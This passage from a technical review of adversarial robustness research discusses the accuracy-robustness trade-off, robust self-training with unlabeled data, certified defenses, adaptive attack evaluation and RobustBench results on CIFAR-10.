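All these robust accuracies come from a ten-step attack and are probably too high. Yang and colleagues repeated the tests with a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn for 20 steps. The robust accuracy of TRADES fell from 48.58% to 46.05%, and that of locally linear regularization from 22.05% to 14.58%. The broad ranking of the methods stayed the same.

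### Does "not intrinsic" follow?

The theorem covers every input that a distribution can produce, but Yang and colleagues measured distances only in finite datasets. They acknowledge that their results therefore "do not imply perfect distributional accuracy and robustness". They argue that close pairs of images from different classes must be rare, since the test sets contained none, and that high accuracy and robustness should still be possible on those sets.

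Separation in a dataset cannot rule out a trade-off in the distribution it came from, as the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues shows. Suppose someone draws 50,000 examples from this distribution, with the 10,000 weak features used above. Two examples of different classes differ on each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the distance between them is the largest of these differences. The smallest distance between the classes will almost certainly exceed 4, which is more than 60 times the attacker's radius of 0.06. In CIFAR-10 the corresponding ratio is about 7. The sample would easily pass the separation test, and some classifier would label all of it correctly under every allowed change, but the trade-off on new examples would be just as severe.

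Yang and colleagues also trained networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, these networks reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy. This shows that a standard network can represent a robust classifier for those particular images, but not that anyone could find one without access to them.

The distance-based classifier has the same weakness, because it requires knowing every possible input of each class. With only a training set, it becomes a nearest-neighbor classifier on raw pixels. That method looks poorly suited to CIFAR-10, where the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label is 0.479, compared with 0.476 when the labels are random. On average, the nearest image of another class is thus almost as close as the nearest image of any class, which suggests that pixel distance carries little information about class. On MNIST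 the two averages are 0.990 and 0.902, so the labels do follow distance there.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any dataset size, there are distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn one that is both accurate and robust from that many examples. In the construction, one small feature reveals the label, but an attacker can erase it. The remaining features are large enough to survive an attack, but they determine the label through an arbitrary lookup table. With 20 two-valued features, the table has about a million entries, and 50,000 examples cover at most 5% of them, so a robust classifier has to guess the rest.

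Network size can also be an obstacle. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that standard networks may need to be exponentially large in the input dimension to reach high robust test accuracy, even when the classes are well separated and a flat boundary divides them. Far smaller networks can reach high robust accuracy on the training set. This matches the pattern in the CIFAR-10 experiments, though a worst-case theorem does not establish that network size caused it.

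The dispute is partly about what "intrinsic" means. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given benchmark, but argue that networks may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when robust training takes those features away. Yang and colleagues make a good case that some classifier could avoid the trade-off on the image benchmarks, but they do not show that a learner could find such a classifier with a realistic amount of data.

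They add that the benchmarks are unusually clean and "may lead to a false sense of security". Overall accuracy can also hide failures on a rare class.

### Reception and later theory

The paper appeared at NeurIPS. One reviewer called the theoretical results "fairly restrictive" and thought the experiments added evidence for insights already in the literature. The meta-reviewer credited Yang and colleagues with "novel and solid contributions" but noted criticism of how they had put the smoothness criterion into practice.

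*The robust way to stack and bag* (Tholeti and Kalyani, 2022) later used the same Lipschitz estimate to combine several networks, giving smoother ones more weight. On MNIST, a weighted average of three convolutional networks had 86.5% robust accuracy, compared with 78.8% for equal weights. The smoothest of the three reached 87.4% on its own. Here too, the most robust model was not the smoothest. A combination that fed the three outputs into a further network reached 94.5% but was less smooth than the smoothest single network.

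Theoretical work also came to assume that classes are separated. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) assumes this to guarantee that a robust classifier exists, on the grounds that the distance between real classes is usually much larger than the attacker's radius.

Hongyang Zhang, who co-wrote the 2020 study, later examined noisy labels, which separation rules out. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) proved that any function that fits noisy training labels too closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order $n^{1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the input dimension. With enough data, a smooth fit becomes impossible. For CIFAR-10, however, $n^{1/d}$ is only about 1.004, so the bound does not rule out a smooth fit.

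Researchers still disagree about whether accuracy and robustness conflict. The literature review in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) cites work by Ilyas and colleagues that proves a misalignment between the two goals, and work by Stutz and colleagues that disputes a conflict. Stutz and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples within the natural range of the data from those outside it.

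Two theoretical papers from 2026 deal with overlapping classes, which the separation theorem does not cover. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. They prove that the regions the two classifiers assign to a class differ by a distance of at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or order ε if the boundary is smooth enough. This supports the view that robustness to small attacks need not reduce accuracy much, provided the classifier can take any shape.

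The result bounds how far the boundary moves, but it does not directly bound how much accuracy falls. With finite data, it requires a number of examples that grows like $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, where $C$ is between 3/2 and 3. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and a radius of 0.031, that number has almost 7,000 digits even with the smallest exponent. The earlier impossibility theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as one about linear classifiers. The two results do not conflict, because the distribution constructed for the earlier theorem has a feature with only two values and so lacks the continuous density that the newer theorem requires.

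Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data. The models are simplified transformers that learn a new task from labeled examples in their input, without any change to their weights. The two classes follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy whenever the means have components along directions with at least two different variances, but not when all those variances are equal.

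A two-feature example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the class means are plus and minus (1, 0.2), and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The most accurate classifier divides each mean by its variance, so it gives the small but steady second feature 20 times the weight of the first. Its clean accuracy is 98.7%, but an attacker who can move inputs a straight-line distance of 0.54 reduces its accuracy to about 0.5%. The best robust classifier relies mainly on the first feature and has 86% clean and 69% robust accuracy.

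Kumano also tested ordinary transformers on real photographs. On two-class tasks from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised average robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%.

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory (Zhao, 2026), still presents the trade-off through a version of the example from Tsipras and colleagues. Zhao claims only that "there are distributions" on which robust classifiers must lose accuracy, which is consistent with the separation theorem.

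## Defenses: unlabeled data, certificates and testing by attack

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, a learner with limited data may not find it. Raghunathan and colleagues explain how this can happen in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's values. In their setting, the true weights make no ordinary or adversarial errors and every training label is correct, yet robust training can worsen predictions on ordinary inputs.

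### How a correct example can raise the error

Their simplest example has three input values and one training example, (0, 0, 1). This example reveals the third weight but nothing about the first two. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, so it sets the first two weights to 0. Suppose the true values of these weights are 1 and 0, and the first two input values vary around zero with variances 1 and 4. The expected squared error on new inputs is

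$$1\cdot(1-0)^2+4\cdot(0-0)^2=1.$$

Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1. The first two weights must now sum to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are 0.5 and 0.5. The error rises to

$$1\cdot(1-0.5)^2+4\cdot(0-0.5)^2=1.25.$$

If the true third weight is also 1, both examples have the label 1. The second could then be a perturbed copy of the first, like those that adversarial training adds.

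The cause is a mismatch between what the learner minimizes and how the data vary. The learner favors small weights equally in every direction, but a mistake in the second weight adds four times as much error as the same mistake in the first. If both variances had been 1, the extra example would have lowered the error from 1 to 0.5.

For the general case, let $v$ be the part of the true weights that the extra examples newly reveal, $w$ the part that stays unknown and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the inputs. The extra examples then reduce the error by

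$$v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v.$$

The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example, the two terms are 1.25 and −1.5, so the error grows by 0.25. The error cannot grow if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the examples together determine every weight.

The second condition explains why this kind of trade-off should fade with more data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they added labeled images. But no amount of data removes the trade-off in the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

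### Robust self-training

Unlabeled inputs show how the data vary and are much cheaper than labeled ones. Robust self-training first trains an ordinary model on the labeled examples, then uses that model to label a large pool of unlabeled inputs, and finally trains a second model robustly on both sets.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the trade-off for linear regression with error-free labels. If there are enough unlabeled inputs to determine $\Sigma$, the new model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

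In the example above, suppose the only allowed change is the one that turns the first training example into the second. Robustness still requires the first two weights to sum to 1. Among such weights, the method picks 0.8 and 0.2, whose predictions on the unlabeled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. The error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, compared with 1 for ordinary training and 1.25 for the model with the extra example.

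Neural networks also improved, though the trade-off did not disappear. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, in percent:

| Training method | Unlabeled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial training with robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
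| TRADES | none | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| TRADES with robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Adding unlabeled images raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training by 4.5 points and its robust accuracy by 12.7 points. Its clean accuracy was still 3.4 points below that of ordinary training, and 4.6 points below that of an ordinary network that used the same unlabeled images. The method did better against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, reaching 95.8% clean and 75.1% robust accuracy, compared with 94.6% and 0.2% for an ordinary network.

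The method came from earlier work. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) introduced it under this name. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) proposed a very similar method at the same time, and two other groups also studied unlabeled data. Percy Liang, a founding member of the center, co-wrote the first paper during the grant period, but its acknowledgments list other funders.

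Carmon and colleagues showed that the extra images matter much more than their labels. On SVHN, at a radius of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with 73,000 labeled images. It rose to 86.0% with 531,000 more images with their labels removed, and to 86.4% with the true labels restored. On CIFAR-10, training with 8,000 labels plus the unlabeled images beat robust training on all 50,000 labels.

They also proved that unlabeled data can close the gap in sample size when the classes are two Gaussian clusters. A classifier trained on few labels mislabels many of the unlabeled inputs, but averaging over many inputs cancels the noise, while the correct labels still outweigh the wrong ones. For neural networks, Raghunathan and colleagues left open how best to use unlabeled data and whether enough of it would remove the trade-off.

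### Certificates from relaxations

The robust accuracies above were measured with attacks and may be too high. A certified defense provides a proof, for a given input, that no allowed change alters the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with both a correct prediction and such a proof, and it can never exceed the true robust accuracy.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, bound how far an attacker can raise the score of a wrong class $j$ above that of the right class $y$:

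$$\max_{x'\in\mathbb{B}(x,\varepsilon)}\left(f_j(x')-f_y(x')\right).$$

If an upper bound on this quantity is negative for every wrong class, the attacker cannot succeed. Computing the exact maximum is too hard for most networks because of their ReLU units, which output $z=\max(a,0)$ for an input $a$. This rule is equivalent to the conditions $z\ge 0$, $z\ge a$ and $z(z-a)=0$. The semidefinite relaxation replaces the products with the entries of a matrix and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite. This permits some combinations of values the network could never produce, so the computed maximum may be too high but never too low.

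An earlier approach, the linear relaxation, bounds each unit separately. Suppose two inputs can each vary between −1 and 1, and an attacker wins if $\max(x_1+x_2,0)+\max(x_1-x_2,0)$ exceeds 2.5. The true maximum is 2, so the attacker always fails. The linear relaxation gives a bound of 3, which is too loose to prove this. The semidefinite relaxation uses the fact that both units depend on the same inputs, and its bound of $1+\sqrt2\approx 2.41$ is tight enough to prove it.

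The method certified 82% of 1,000 MNIST digits at a radius of 0.1 for an adversarially trained four-layer network. The PGD attack left 91% correctly classified, so the true robust accuracy is between 82% and 91%. The linear relaxation certified none of the digits. The method took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, or about 17 days for all 1,000. Because it required so much computation, available software could not handle convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

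This work largely predates the center. The grant began on October 1, 2018, according to *End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems*, a project page on the research website CPS-VO. The paper appeared a month later and acknowledges other funders.

### Certificates for text

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) has a clearer link to the center because it acknowledges NSF award 1805310, which McDaniel and colleagues list as the center's grant. It considers an attacker who may replace every word of a text with a similar one, such as "made" with "delivered". Each word has at most eight substitutes, but a typical film review in the test data still has about $10^{31}$ permitted versions.

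Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every number inside the network. A network represents each word by a list of numbers, and the substitutes for a word set the limits for each number in its list. Suppose $a$ can lie between 0.2 and 0.5, and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. A unit that computes $2a-b$ must then lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The limits are computed layer by layer until they bound the loss. Training minimizes a mix of the ordinary loss and this worst-case bound, which also tightens the intervals.

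The task was to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The best network had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on 1,000 reviews and an accuracy of 75.0% under a search-based attack, so its robust accuracy on those reviews lies between these two figures. An ordinarily trained network of the same type had 7.9% accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. The proof covers only the listed substitutions, not paraphrases or inserted words.

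*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), released the same month, applied the same technique to changes in single characters as well as words. But *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found interval bounds too loose to certify anything for BERT, a larger and widely used language model, because the intervals widen exponentially with depth. The paper's own method certified 76.45% on IMDB.

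### What replaced relaxations for images

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks have replaced relaxations as the best-performing methods when the attacker's limit is a straight-line distance. Lipschitz networks are designed to limit how fast their outputs can change.

Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times and takes a majority vote over the network's answers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review, shows that the noise itself limits how fast the vote shares can change, whatever the underlying network. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two leading classes get shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the vote, the certified radius is

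$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian probability function used earlier. With σ = 0.25 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.32. The vote shares are estimates from samples, so a certificate can be wrong, typically with a probability below 0.1%. *LipNeXt* (2026) considers even this too risky for critical uses and notes that each image needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network. Lipschitz networks avoid both problems.

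Unlabeled data also improved certified accuracy. Carmon and colleagues combined smoothing with robust self-training and raised it on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 63.8% for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 2/255 moves it a straight-line distance of 0.435, so they certified that distance. The usual radius of 8/255 would require certifying a distance of 1.74, which is much harder.

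### Several kinds of change at once

All these defenses assume that the designer knows what kind of change the attacker will make. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tried to train one network against several kinds, such as small changes to every pixel and large changes to a few. One of their methods trains on whichever kind of change most increases the network's error on each image. Dan Boneh was a founding member of the center, and Florian Tramèr was his doctoral student at Stanford.

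Networks trained against several kinds of change at once came closer to resisting all of them, but resisted each kind less well than networks trained against that kind alone. The computation needed for training also grew in proportion to the number of kinds. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) pursued the same goal with less computation by training on randomly chosen kinds instead of all of them at once.

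*Auto-ART* (2026) still finds this weakness, reporting a "multi-norm worst-case gap" that averages 23.5 points across ten CIFAR-10 networks, so a score against one kind of change is a poor guide to scores against others. Ordinary bad weather can also be a problem. In a demonstration in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust networks by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly labeled 74.4% of images with heavy artificial fog, while the network from Carmon and colleagues correctly labeled 31.1%. Adversarial training does help on average across many types of image damage.

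### Defenses that failed stronger tests

Weak attacks make a defense look stronger than it is, so researchers also use adaptive attacks, which they design with full knowledge of the defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and defeated all of them, although the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that worked on every defense and concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

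The field nevertheless adopted an automated test, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool for RobustBench. Croce and colleagues agree that adaptive attacks are necessary in general, but argue that an automated test is mostly accurate if the benchmark restricts which defenses may enter. They exclude defenses that use randomness, run an optimization at test time or leave attackers without usable gradients. They also accept results from adaptive attacks and list the lowest known robust accuracy for each network. This is a reasonable compromise for ranking similar networks, but testing a new type of defense still requires a custom attack.

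AutoAttack lowered many earlier estimates of robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues had measured 55.4% for the published TRADES network and 62.5% for their own. AutoAttack reduced these figures to 53.08% and 59.53%.

### Attacks that break the rules of their domain

Attacks can also make a system look weaker than it is. The network traffic finding on the center's poster comes from *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), a paper on detecting network intrusions and phishing. Its method learns rules from ordinary data and expresses them as logical statements. For example, UDP and TCP are separate ways of sending data, so a record of a UDP packet with TCP settings describes traffic that cannot exist.

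According to the paper, up to 82% of PGD's adversarial examples broke such rules, slightly above the poster's figure. The poster's 34% for restored accuracy comes from a single domain, and the rules alone are not a defense. An earlier study, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), had already introduced attacks that obey such rules and used them against intrusion detectors. RobustBench does not include these rules. It covers only images, with either distance-limited changes or common kinds of image damage.

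### Current results on CIFAR-10

These are AutoAttack results or lower, at a radius of 8/255, from the RobustBench table:

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Highest clean accuracy among robust networks | 2024 | 95.23 | 68.06 |
| Highest robust accuracy | 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

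In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the network by Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first for robustness. The network with the highest clean accuracy combines an ordinary network with a robust one.

Later work still trained on extra inputs but often used artificial images instead of collected photographs. Zekai Wang and colleagues used images from diffusion models, a type of image generator. With the same network design as Carmon and colleagues, they reached 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was 2.3 points below that of the ordinary network in the table, compared with a gap of 5.1 points in 2019. The narrowing gap fits the finite-data account of the trade-off, although training methods also improved.

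Some ordinary networks are more accurate than the one in the table, however. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones, the best of which has 99.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Where there was a published result for an ordinary network of exactly the same design, robust networks were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

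Certified accuracy has no comparable ranking, because papers certify against different kinds of change. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 86.1% on CIFAR-10 when the changes to an image's 3,072 numbers add up to at most 0.5. An attacker with the usual radius of 8/255 can change each number by that much, for a total of about 96. The method's figures also depend on how well a linear approximation fits the network near each image.
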